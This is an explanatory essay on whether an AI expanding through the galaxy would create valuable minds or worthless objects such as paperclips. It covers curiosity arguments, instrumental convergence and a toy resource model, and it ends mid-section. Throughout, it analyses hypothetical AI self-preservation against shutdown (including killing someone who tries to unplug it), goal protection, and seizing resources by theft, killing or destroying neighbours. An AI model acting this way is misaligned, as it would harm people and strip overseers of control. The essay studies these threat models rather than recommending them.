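# Would an AI That Spread Through the Galaxy Fill It With Valuable Experience or With Worthless Objects?

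## The question, its terms and what is at stake

An expansionist AI is an AI, or a civilization of AIs, that spreads from star to star and controls the resources it reaches. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s about what one would do, because its choices would determine what happens to billions of stars.

The debate centers on two imagined outcomes. In one, the AI fills the galaxy with thriving minds, which could be people, digital people, or creatures unlike any on Earth. Their lives would be valuable experience, meaning conscious life that is good for the one who lives it. In the other, the AI turns the same planets and starlight into paperclips or other equally worthless objects, along with the machinery for making more.

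People call both kinds of galaxy wasteful, in different senses. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for debates about how to do the most good, separates the cost of delayed expansion from the cost of failed or flawed expansion. A galaxy of thriving minds can waste resources by filling up late, since stars burn for millions of years with nobody there to use the light. In the paperclip galaxy nothing need sit idle. Every tonne has a use, and the waste lies in the good lives that the same tonne could have supported. (By the AI's own measure, a planet of happy people is a planet's worth of missing paperclips, so talk of waste always assumes some standard of value.)

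### Where the paperclips come from

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip example twice to discuss superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first used it to show that such an intellect need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the AI transforms the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Because this scenario includes factories, it raises the question of whether they would need workers capable of experience.

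Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, used the same image at about the same time. He founded the discussion forum LessWrong, whose wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes an AI that values something humans would consider almost worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. The entry traces the idea to a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, a futurist discussion group. The earliest such post that searchers have found dates from March 2003. On Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, Yudkowsky claimed credit for the idea but qualified the claim with "as far as I know".

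The new name reflects a dispute over the moral of the story. Many readers took it to be about a machine that is asked for paperclips and never stops making them. In that version the humans chose the wrong goal, which specialists call an outer alignment failure. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky later clarified that he had meant an inner alignment failure, in which the humans give the AI some other goal, quite possibly a sensible one, but its internal processes settle on making a tiny, meaningless pattern that looks arbitrary to any human.

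Bostrom describes programmers who make a mistake in the AI's goal system, which is closer to the factory-order reading, so it is partly understandable that readers took it that way. But the two versions call for different remedies. Better instructions might prevent the factory disaster but would do little to stop an AI from making squiggles that its instructions never mentioned. In both versions the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or humanity would endorse.

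### Two kinds of goal

Suppose a woman runs for a bus because she wants to see her grandmother. The visit is a terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake. Catching the bus is an instrumental goal, which she wants because it helps her achieve another goal. If her grandmother turns up at the woman's front door, the woman no longer wants to catch the bus.

A paperclip maximizer is a superintelligence whose only terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It wants iron, energy and spacecraft only as means to that goal. The thought experiment relies on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal, so a brilliant mind could care only about paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will share instrumental goals, such as surviving and gathering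 resources. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

### How much is within reach

The expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing that leaves now can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies within that distance.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated its size by designing the expedition. Their design uses self-replicating probes (also called von Neumann probes), spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Automated machinery takes Mercury apart and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors. The collectors power fixed launchers, which fire at least two probes at every galaxy in range, and each probe carries a self-copying payload of about 30 grams. The version that uses the most energy needs about six hours of the Sun's output, hence the title.

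Braking limits the speed, because each probe has to carry the fuel that will stop it. Armstrong and Sandberg matched three launch speeds to three kinds of rocket (the distances below are conversions from their parsecs):

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Farthest reach | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
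| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion |

The paper identifies rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. If space held ten times as many large dust grains as the paper assumes, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a larger total of about 20 billion galaxies within 16.5 billion light-years, containing between 10²¹ (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) and 10²³ stars. One reason is that his figure is the limit for light. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and a coasting object loses speed as space expands, so even probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light cover only about half of Ord's volume. Ord also uses a newer estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, which is more than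 double the earlier one because that counted only bright galaxies. The difference between coasting and powered flight matters most at low speeds. A craft that stopped along the way to reaccelerate, and so averaged half the speed of light, would reach half as far as light does. It could reach an eighth of the volume, containing some 2.5 billion galaxies, compared with the 116 million in the table for probes that coast after launching at half the speed of light.

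All of these numbers are based on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord warns that cosmologists have not settled this. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, or if it stopped, there might be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies.

About three galaxies become unreachable every year, roughly one in five billion of those still within reach. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be offset if it improved what a civilization achieved in each galaxy by the same proportion. The two senses of waste therefore look very unequal. An expansionist AI with good aims that set out a million years late would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, whereas one that left tomorrow to make squiggles could lose nearly all the value in every galaxy it reached.

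Estimating how many lives the stars could support takes more guesswork. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts from 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own. He assumes that computers powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star and dividing by the operations per mind gives 10³⁸, which is his estimate of the potential human lives lost for every century that we delay settling the supercluster.

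Another of his estimates, reported on the EA Forum, covers every star humanity might eventually reach and puts the total at around 10³⁵ biological humans or 10⁵⁸ digital minds. It assumes 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, a thousand times fewer than Ord counts.

Toby Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, regards earlier estimates of this kind as deliberately very conservative, since Bostrom assumes an average of only a billion lives per century in each star system. Newberry also cautions that these are estimates of how many people could exist, not of how many to expect. The choice between 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ depends on whether software can host a mind with a welfare of its own. Someone who doubts that it can should use the smaller but still enormous number.

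### Where the value could lie

A galaxy under an AI's control could hold value in four places: the life that already exists, the AI itself, the minds it runs as workers, and whatever it finally builds. People discussing the paperclip maximizer often don't distinguish these, and several disagreements arise because they count different ones.

Existing life is small on this scale, but we can be most confident that it matters morally. Humans and many other animals are moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, and we can recognize that killing them is a loss without a theory of machine minds. Their fate could also differ from that of the rest of the galaxy. An AI might destroy humanity and then create trillions of excellent lives, or it might leave everyone on Earth unharmed and make paperclips out of everything else.

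The AI itself might have experiences. Bostrom left this open in 2003, writing that an artificial intellect's inner conscious life, "if it has one", may be quite different from ours. If a single system did have experiences and ran for billions of years, it could account for a large share of all the experience in its galaxy, good or bad.

A project that spans a galaxy also has to design equipment, repair it and deal with surprises, and the AI might give those jobs to separate minds. Bostrom notes that copying software minds takes almost no resources once the hardware exists, so they could soon exist in great numbers. He also allows that one concentrated super-intellect might be more efficient, in which case there would be few of these workers or none.

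Any good in the workers' lives would be by-product value, which is value that arises while an agent pursues something else. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich. By-products can also be bad. If distress made workers more productive, a maximizer indifferent to their welfare would have no reason to spare them from it.

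The last of the four is the finished product. If it has any value, that is usually because the AI aimed at it. Paperclips have almost no value, but an AI with a different terminal goal might build minds as its product, and those minds could matter far more than the workers that made them. Of the four, only existing life can be counted with any confidence, since the others depend partly on whether machines can feel anything.

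### Three ways to score the same galaxy

People who knew every fact about a galaxy would still disagree about how good it was, because they hold different accounts of welfare, meaning what makes a life go well for the one living it. Philosophers commonly sort these accounts into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts. On preference-based accounts, welfare depends on whether someone gets what they want. On objective-list accounts, certain goods, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

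Suppose a paperclip maximizer has killed everyone on Earth and now runs a quadrillion conscious workers. They feel mildly content. They want only more paperclips, and they get them. They know a lot about metallurgy, but they have no friends and never wonder what the paperclips are for.

A hedonist would add up the workers' mild contentment, and across a quadrillion workers the total could far exceed all the happiness in human history. On a simple preference-based account, the galaxy might be better still, since every worker has one overriding desire that is repeatedly satisfied. More demanding versions discount desires that somebody engineered or that would not survive reflection. On an objective-list account, the metallurgy has some value and perhaps the achievement does too, but the workers' lives are stunted even if they are content.

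Small changes to the case would make the verdicts differ more. If the workers felt nothing pleasant or unpleasant while their wishes still came true, the hedonist's total would drop to zero. If they stayed content but secretly longed to stop, the preference score would fall, but the hedonist would count no loss unless the longing hurt. On all three accounts, the deaths on Earth are still a terrible harm to those who had good lives ahead of them, though the accounts differ on how much value, if any, the workers' lives add.

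### Three positions

People disagree about which outcome to expect. Some hold that any truly intelligent system would come to value understanding, and so would preserve the minds it found and create more. They think a galaxy of paperclips is unlikely because an AI intelligent enough to build one would no longer want to.

Others hold that almost any terminal goal leads a capable agent to take everything within reach. They expect such an agent to destroy existing life and replace it with something worthless, because very few possible goals include anyone's welfare.

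A third group accepts that an AI's goals may be strange but argues that its expansion need not destroy value. The minds that do its work might have lives worth living, and sparing existing life might take very few of its resources.

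## The case that intelligence brings a love of understanding

Optimists about an expansionist AI start from the idea that nobody becomes brilliant without caring how things work, and that an AI that cared would rather study a living planet than melt it down. Several well-known people have said something similar, but for different reasons, and none of them defends the whole argument.

### Four versions of the view

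Elon Musk gave the best-known version of this argument in July 2023, in a public audio talk about the goals of his AI company, xAI. He thought the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). His reason was that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than we are.

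Musk expanded on this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Stripe co-founder John Collison on 5 February 2026 (Ma 2026, in *Fortune*). In the transcript, which Patel published as *Elon Musk*, Musk tries to derive everything he wants from xAI's mission of understanding the universe. He argues that understanding the universe requires existing and being curious. It also requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI with this mission would want more of both, and more kinds of both. It would keep humanity going too, because a curious mind would want to know what becomes of us. Wiping us out, he says, would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and would destroy the information that humanity contains.

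Patel pointed out that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany discovered new physics, so seeking the truth about nature evidently doesn't stop people from serving a terrible cause. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will do their physics inside it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, saying the Nazis nearly executed him for being more interested in reaching the Moon than in building weapons. Patel replied that von Braun still helped them.

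Musk said that an AI might not stick to its mission and that humans won't control anything vastly more intelligent than they are, so the best plan he could think of was to try to give it the right values. His view is mostly about design. He expects good things from an AI that somebody has deliberately made curious, which is a weaker claim than that every intelligent AI would become curious.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, comes closer to the stronger claim. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for *Scientific American*, he describes his research on "artificial curiosity", which began in 1990. These systems invent their own goals and experiments and earn rewards for creating and solving problems they couldn't solve before. He expects their descendants to spread using self-replicating robot factories, transforming the solar system, then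 the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe over billions of years. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he predicts the expansion will start this century.

In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber said he expects curious AIs to do better than others, because an AI without the freedom to set its own goals won't become as smart as one that has it.

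He is much less reassuring than Musk about what these AIs would find interesting. In the 2017 essay he expects some to stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", and most to care more about the opportunities in space. In an interview with the consultancy BCG, he observed that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs, and predicted that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs. (He also observed that being smarter than ants doesn't lead us to kill them all.)

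James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, predicted in his 2019 book *Novacene* that electronic beings would emerge from AI. They would think 10,000 times faster than people and take over our job of understanding the cosmos. He speculated that intelligence might eventually spread through all of it. His hope for our safety rested on the new beings' practical needs rather than their curiosity. He thought they would need a cool planet as much as we do, and would therefore have a reason to preserve life, since living things keep the Earth cool. This reason holds only while they need the Earth, so it offers little reassurance about an AI that can live around any star.

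In *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017), the writer Venkatesh Rao proposes that intelligence is the ability to think interesting thoughts, where an interesting thought is one that somebody enjoys thinking. He calls this autotelic intelligence, using a term for activities that people do for their own sake. He contrasts it with functional intelligence, which works on a problem until it has the answer and then stops. His example of the functional kind is a sea creature that uses its brain when young to find a good rock, attaches itself, and then eats the brain because it no longer needs it.

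In Rao's terms, a paperclip collector is merely functional. Rao expects autotelic AIs, which think for pleasure, to be excellent partners in exploring the universe because they would look for company that can surprise them.

### The argument in three steps

Put together, these views suggest the following argument:

1. Intelligence requires curiosity, because an agent that never investigates anything can't learn how the world works.
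2. Curiosity becomes an end in itself, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would want to understand things whether or not that helped with its other goals.
3. Minds are the most interesting things there are, so an AI that wanted to understand things would keep the minds it found and create more.

Musk mainly argues that a curious AI would preserve minds, and he hopes xAI can supply the curiosity. Schmidhuber thinks intelligence needs curiosity and builds it into his systems as a goal, but he doubts that human minds would hold an advanced AI's attention for long. A curious AI might preserve minds or discover moral truths, but neither possibility offers much hope about AIs in general unless intelligence tends to produce a love of understanding.

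Rao's definition of intelligence doesn't tell us whether the systems that could conquer a galaxy would enjoy thinking. If we call a mind intelligent only when it enjoys thinking, then every intelligent AI is curious by definition. But a joyless machine that could outplan every government on Earth could still take over the galaxy, and we would only need another name for it. Rao accepts that such a functional intelligence might solve very complex problems.

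### Investigating without enjoying it

"Curiosity" can mean the behavior of investigating unfamiliar things or the feeling of delight in finding things out. Any capable agent needs the behavior, because an AI without it would miss facts it needed and might be destroyed by a danger it overlooked. The feeling usually comes with a belief that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. The hopeful argument depends on an AI having something like the feeling, or at least a goal that has the same effect.

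In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent can be intelligent without loving understanding. It can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is roughly how much better its decisions would turn out if it knew the answer. Suppose you notice an odd patch of soil. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that it hides treasure worth $10,000, and digging would take effort you value at $5. The dig is worth $10 on average, which is more than $5, so you should dig even if you have no interest in soil.

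An obvious objection is that the most valuable discoveries are often ones whose value nobody could have predicted, so a person with a taste for oddities might find them when a calculating machine would have no reason to look. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our sense of which oddities deserve a look comes from experience, mostly our ancestors' experience. A machine could study past cases in which useless-looking information turned out to matter, notice what they had in common and set aside some effort for similar cases. For example, it might always investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discolored soil only when digging takes little effort.

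They also doubt that human curiosity is especially well tuned. For a long time people were satisfied with the theory that thunderstorms happen when Thor is angry. The real explanation is far more useful, but its mathematics bores many students who have to learn it. Our sense of wonder evolved long before anyone studied physics, and there has been little time for it to adapt since.

Schmidhuber's claim about freedom is harder to dismiss, because it concerns which systems become most capable. He compares his systems to babies, who learn by making up their own experiments. If he is right, an AI confined to tasks that people set for it would fall behind. But choosing experiments requires freedom only over instrumental goals. A paperclip maximizer could allow research on any subject, with no deadline, as long as that policy had produced more paperclips in the past. Schmidhuber's argument shows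 that intelligence brings a love of understanding only if an AI also needs freedom over its terminal goals to keep up, and the example of the babies doesn't establish that.

The chess program Stockfish is a counterexample to the idea that excellence requires enjoyment. It beats the best human players, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody had to give it a thrill at winning. Chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, so this is weak evidence about an agent that has to do original science, but it does show that a task may not require the drive humans rely on to do it.

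### How a means turns into an end

Curiosity can become an end in itself, as it did in humans. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and have children, so evolution made it pleasant. People now read about black holes even though doing so won't help them have more children. Rao compares thinking to sex and eating, which we keep doing for pleasure whatever their biological function. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison and adds that sex stays fun when people use birth control. They agree about this history but disagree about whether something similar should happen to an AI.

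*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. This kind of boredom doesn't make us mind repeating very basic things, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as thinking. For activities between these extremes, we want a steady trickle of novelty that keeps teaching us new things. Playing one level of a video game forever wouldn't provide that novelty, even if the pixels were a slightly different color each time.

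In the post, Yudkowsky warns against assuming that any rational agent would share this preference. Every agent with limited time has to divide it between exploring (looking for better options) and exploiting (using the best option it has found). The textbook example is a row of levers that pay out different amounts, with too little time to try them all. A good player pulls some of them, works out how much the payouts vary, and then sticks with the best lever found until time runs out. Human boredom is only one way of handling this trade-off, and Yudkowsky doesn't think it's the most efficient.

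His paperclip maximizer first puts a lot of resources into thinking about better ways to harvest stars and bend wire. It always repeats the best method it has found so far. As improvements become rarer, thinking becomes less useful, and the AI does less of it. Eventually it uses almost all its resources to make paperclips by a single method, with no desire for variety.

Rao expects much the same from a functional intelligence. He imagines paperclip collectors that turn their own brains into paperclips once there is nothing left to work out. So he and Yudkowsky largely agree about how a mind that thinks only for results would end up, but they disagree about whether to expect that kind of mind.

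An observer might not be able to tell an AI that loved knowledge from a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky notes that a maximizer might harvest resources for a long time before it made its first paperclip. During that time it could build enormous telescopes and run experiments on stars, just as an AI that loved knowledge would.

In a comment on the post, Tim Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had chosen a convenient example. He argued that the main outward sign of boredom is that an agent avoids searching the same place repeatedly, and that any efficient agent will do this while most of the territory is unexplored. In his view, the maximizer stops exploring only because it has run out of things worth finding. He concluded that boredom is useful to practically any agent, whatever its final goal. He later added that working out how to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments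 would have to be so large. Another commenter argued that there are always new problem-solving methods to discover, so an intelligent agent need never run out of things to learn.

In 2011, Tyler reported Yudkowsky's response, which was that any ideal decision-maker would find a form of boredom useful, but that this form leads to a future we would regard as boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky asserted this without much argument, and that seems a fair description of the exchange.

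But Tyler's own point is not enough to support the hopeful view. An AI that is bored in his sense moves from one alloy to the next because the next might make better paperclips. It has no reason to move on to music or to wonder what whales are saying. Tyler does show that the exploring could last a very long time. If it lasted for billions of years, it would make up much of the galaxy's history.

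People also disagree about how bad the repetition would be. One commenter saw no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once we had met our obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere. A hedonist can agree, since on their view a blissful moment is worth as much the millionth time as the first. Yudkowsky's verdict relies on novelty being valuable in itself, which fits better with an objective-list account of welfare. This disagreement doesn't matter for paperclips, because they feel no pleasure.

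### Could an AI choose to become curious?

Yudkowsky and Soares return to repetition with an AI that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible, a vaguer goal than making paperclips. (They don't expect a real AI to want this.) It can't calculate the ideal cheesecake in advance, so it has to experiment. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one over its first million years, trying every plausible cheesecake and never repeating a recipe. Once further improvements were negligible, it would fill the remaining galaxies with the best one. Poor technology wouldn't hold it back, because a whole galaxy leaves plenty of room to test every invention that might help. Although the AI would know that a human would find the result dull, it wouldn't care.

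Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an AI would decide to give itself the pleasure people take in discovery, even if it noticed how much they enjoy it. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can foresee that if it rewired itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It can also foresee that it would make fewer cubes, since some of its resources would go into being happy. It judges the plan by the goal it has now, so it declines. Most of us would likewise turn down a pill that made us obsessed with titanium cubes, even if we knew we'd be grateful afterwards.

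This reasoning also gives an AI that is already curious a reason to stay curious. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic drive to explore might well replace it with a value-of-information calculation, which would never lead it to spend time on useless puzzle games. But if the AI valued discovery for its own sake, the swap would give it less of what it wanted, and it should refuse for the same reason that the cube maximizer refuses happiness. They allow for this in a footnote, predicting pressure toward efficiency in AIs that don't "otherwise prefer" to explore in an emotional way. If their argument works, it is a reason to doubt that an AI would pick up a love of understanding merely by becoming more intelligent, but not a reason to expect an AI that had the love from the start to lose it.

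A lot depends on how the AI got its first goals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may end up wanting some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. If early training rewarded an AI for exploring, the AI might develop its own desires about information. But they would still bet heavily against those desires resembling human curiosity.

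Schmidhuber has shown that engineers can deliberately build something like curiosity into a machine. In a design he dates to 1990, one neural network produces outputs and a second tries to predict their consequences. The second network learns to reduce its errors, while the first learns to produce outputs whose consequences the second still gets wrong. The system needs no further purpose to keep it going. This is good evidence that a machine can have curiosity as a terminal goal, but poor evidence that intelligence leads to curiosity by itself, because a programmer had to choose to reward the first network for the second's errors and could have chosen a different reward.

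Even at xAI, it isn't obvious that training rewards curiosity. Patel told Musk that most of the computing power used in training goes into getting models to solve problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, and that models can learn to cheat the check. Musk replied that reality is the best check, since a badly designed rocket blows up. Both kinds of check reward a working answer, which is what Rao would call functional. A system might also come to enjoy the search, as people did, but neither Patel nor Musk explained why it should.

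Another difficulty is instrumental convergence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk needs to explain why his plan would hold up against it. Even if xAI succeeded completely, an AI that loved understanding would need telescopes, computers and energy, so it would have the same reasons as a paperclip maximizer to gather resources.

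### How much of a galaxy would go to research?

A made-up example helps to show what the argument between Tyler and Yudkowsky depends on. Suppose a paperclip maximizer controls a galaxy of N = 100 billion star systems. It devotes r of them to research, and these make no paperclips. The others waste some of their material through ignorance, and the wasted share is 1/(1 + r). With no research they waste everything, with one research system they waste half, and with nine they waste a tenth. As long as r is small compared with N, the total loss, measured in star systems, is approximately:

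r + N/(1 + r)

When the AI assigns one more system to research, it loses that system's output but prevents about N/(1 + r)² systems' worth of waste. The AI should keep adding research systems until the loss equals the waste prevented, which happens when (1 + r)² = N. At that point r is close to the square root of N, or about 316,000 systems.

| Systems doing research | Wasted by the others | Total loss |
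|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 1,000 | 99.9 million | 99.9 million |
| 316,000 | 316,000 | 632,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 billion |

The best choice is to use about 0.0003 per cent of the galaxy for research and the rest for paperclips. From a distance the galaxy would look like an enormous factory, even though the research would far exceed anything in human history.

Now suppose that every doubling of research doubles the output of each factory system, no matter how much research has already been done. If r of the galaxy's N systems do research and the rest are factories, total output is proportional to (N − r) × r. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the AI should put half the galaxy, 50 billion systems, into research.

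Most real cases would presumably fall somewhere between these. Suppose that ten times as much research raises each factory's output by only 26 per cent, which makes total output proportional to (N − r) × r^0.1. Even with returns this weak, the best share for research is one eleventh, or about 9 billion systems, nearly 30,000 times as many as in the first example. The share is tiny in that example because the AI can't do better than wasting nothing, which limits what it can gain from knowing more. If the returns diminish but never reach a limit, a large part of the galaxy could stay devoted to research.

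A limit seems likely for paperclips, because a tonne of metal can't make more than a tonne of paperclips however clever the manufacturer is. The cheesecake example also has a limit, which is the tastiest possible recipe. Tyler's case would be stronger with a goal that always leaves room for a better method. Rao suggests that mathematics might be an inexhaustible source of interest, and an AI whose goal kept requiring new mathematics might never finish exploring.

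But even an AI that gave half its galaxy to research would do so to make more paperclips. It would use its laboratories in 50 billion star systems to study only what improved production, and it would close them if they stopped increasing the total number of paperclips it could make.

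## The case that almost any goal leads to taking resources

An AI that loved understanding would gather resources, just as a paperclip maximizer would. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI with a goal would do the same. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show the same few tendencies, which he called drives, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, he gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. He expects it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

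Bostrom (2012) stated the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests that the AI feels an urge. People with very different goals all fill out tax returns, he points out, though nobody has a drive to do so.

### The drives one by one

Self-protection is the simplest of these drives. A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that nothing in the robot's goal counts against murder. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug it, the robot would have a reason to kill him. Bostrom's version requires only that the agent's goal extends into the future and that the agent could help achieve it by continuing to exist. He also notes that software can copy itself, so an AI might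 not mind losing any particular machine as long as something with the same goal carried on.

Omohundro and Bostrom also expect an AI to protect its goal, for the same reason that the titanium-cube maximizer refuses to rewire itself for happiness. There are exceptions. For example, Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a new terminal goal, and let others inspect the change, so that they would trust it enough to make deals with it.

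Self-improvement is attractive because an AI benefits from a better algorithm for as long as it exists. Omohundro thinks AIs would also remove their own inconsistencies. His example is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so burns fuel going round in circles. Bostrom is more cautious, because clearing up muddled beliefs takes effort and an agent may lose little by keeping them if it never meets anyone who could exploit them. He expects the incentive for an AI to improve its thinking to become very strong if it has fairly open-ended goals and could become the first superintelligence.

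Both writers also expect AIs to want better technology. Omohundro says they would try to use every joule and atom as efficiently as possible. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no serious rivals would probably develop self-replicating probes because they would be useful for so many goals.

### Why an AI would want more than it needs

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and usable energy, and a simple goal gives an agent no reason to care whom it hurts while collecting them. Omohundro's chess robot needs computers to think with and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into other machines and rob banks. He extends the point to space, where most resources are. An AI that reached those resources early could use them for longer and stop others from claiming them. If they already had an owner, it might trade for them, steal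 them or kill the owner.

Bostrom considers the objection that people accumulate wealth mostly to gain status, friends and mates, so a superintelligence with nobody to impress might be satisfied with enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world to live in.

He rejects this for two reasons. With mature technology, an AI could turn raw matter into almost anything, including faster thought, backup copies, defenses or whole simulated civilizations. It would also need very few resources to get the matter, since a single successful self-replicating probe and its descendants could settle a large part of the observable universe. Even a small benefit would therefore justify expanding. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to harvest other stars, because it could use them to compute the best way to arrange the planet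 and to build ever stronger defenses around it.

Impatience might hold an AI back, but only partly. Suppose an agent discounts the future, valuing resources less by a fixed percentage for every year it has to wait. Bostrom points out that it would never reach a date after which expansion stopped being worthwhile, because waiting shrinks the cost of a future probe by the same factor as the payoff. If the agent launches a probe t years from now at cost c, and the journey takes T years and yields resources worth R, the plan's value today is:

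e^(−dt) × (R × e^(−dT) − c)

Here d is the yearly discount rate. The launch date changes the size of the result but never makes a good plan bad.

A long journey can deter an AI that values later rewards less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an eight-year trip to a nearby star reduces the value of the reward by about 8 per cent. A trip to the Andromeda galaxy takes at least 2.5 million years, which divides the value by a number with nearly 11,000 digits, and nothing in Andromeda could make up for that. An AI with this discount rate could take the whole Milky Way, star by star, and never leave it.

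Bostrom lists other exceptions, including agents that lack an easy way to travel through space and latecomers who find that others have already claimed everything. He also admits that possible rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

A different objection is that no chess program has ever tried to take resources from the outside world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, so a strategy that involves the outside world isn't a move at all. This seems right about Stockfish. But Omohundro's robot would have to be a different kind of system, one whose plans could include plugs, owners and banks. An expansionist AI would too, since it couldn't reach another star without planning about the physical world.

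### Goals that come to an end

An AI can have a use for more resources even if its goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that all 32 exist and meet the specifications. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI will keep checking, and keep gathering resources for more checks, unless something else has a higher expected value.

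Even a limited goal, such as making a million paperclips, can give an AI a reason to take more resources. Suppose an AI scores 1 if the million exist and 0 if they don't, and it is already 99.9999 per cent sure of success. It could turn a spare moon into inspection equipment and remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt, which would raise its expected score by 0.0000009. A strict maximizer will take the moon if it has no other use for it and loses nothing by taking it. A second moon would add only a tenth as much, but the AI would take it for the same reason.

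But small changes to the goal can remove this incentive. If the AI loses a millionth of a point for every tonne it uses, it would lose far more points than it gained by using even one moon. A deadline may remove only part of the incentive. An AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist next Friday gains nothing from other stars, because the nearest is more than four light-years away, but it might still seize every computer on Earth before then.

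Another approach is satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, aren't sure this would be safe, since a plan to build a second, more ambitious AI might count as good enough.

So a modest target isn't much protection unless the goal also limits the time or resources the AI would spend on it. With such limits, the AI might never leave home. That would be good for anyone living nearby, but we would still know little about what would happen to the galaxy if a different AI, without those limits, did leave.

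### A toy universe

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares tested Omohundro's reasoning in a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and an agent can gather resources in one and use them in another.

In the simplest version, called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The AI can burn a cell containing a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much each region matters to its goal.

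Suppose the AI starts with no energy and cares only about its own region, which reads 0000. The neighboring region reads 1011, and the people who live there like it that way.

| Plan | AI's region at the end | Neighbors' region at the end | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the neighbors alone | X1X1 | 1011 | 2 |
| Burn the neighbors' region | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |

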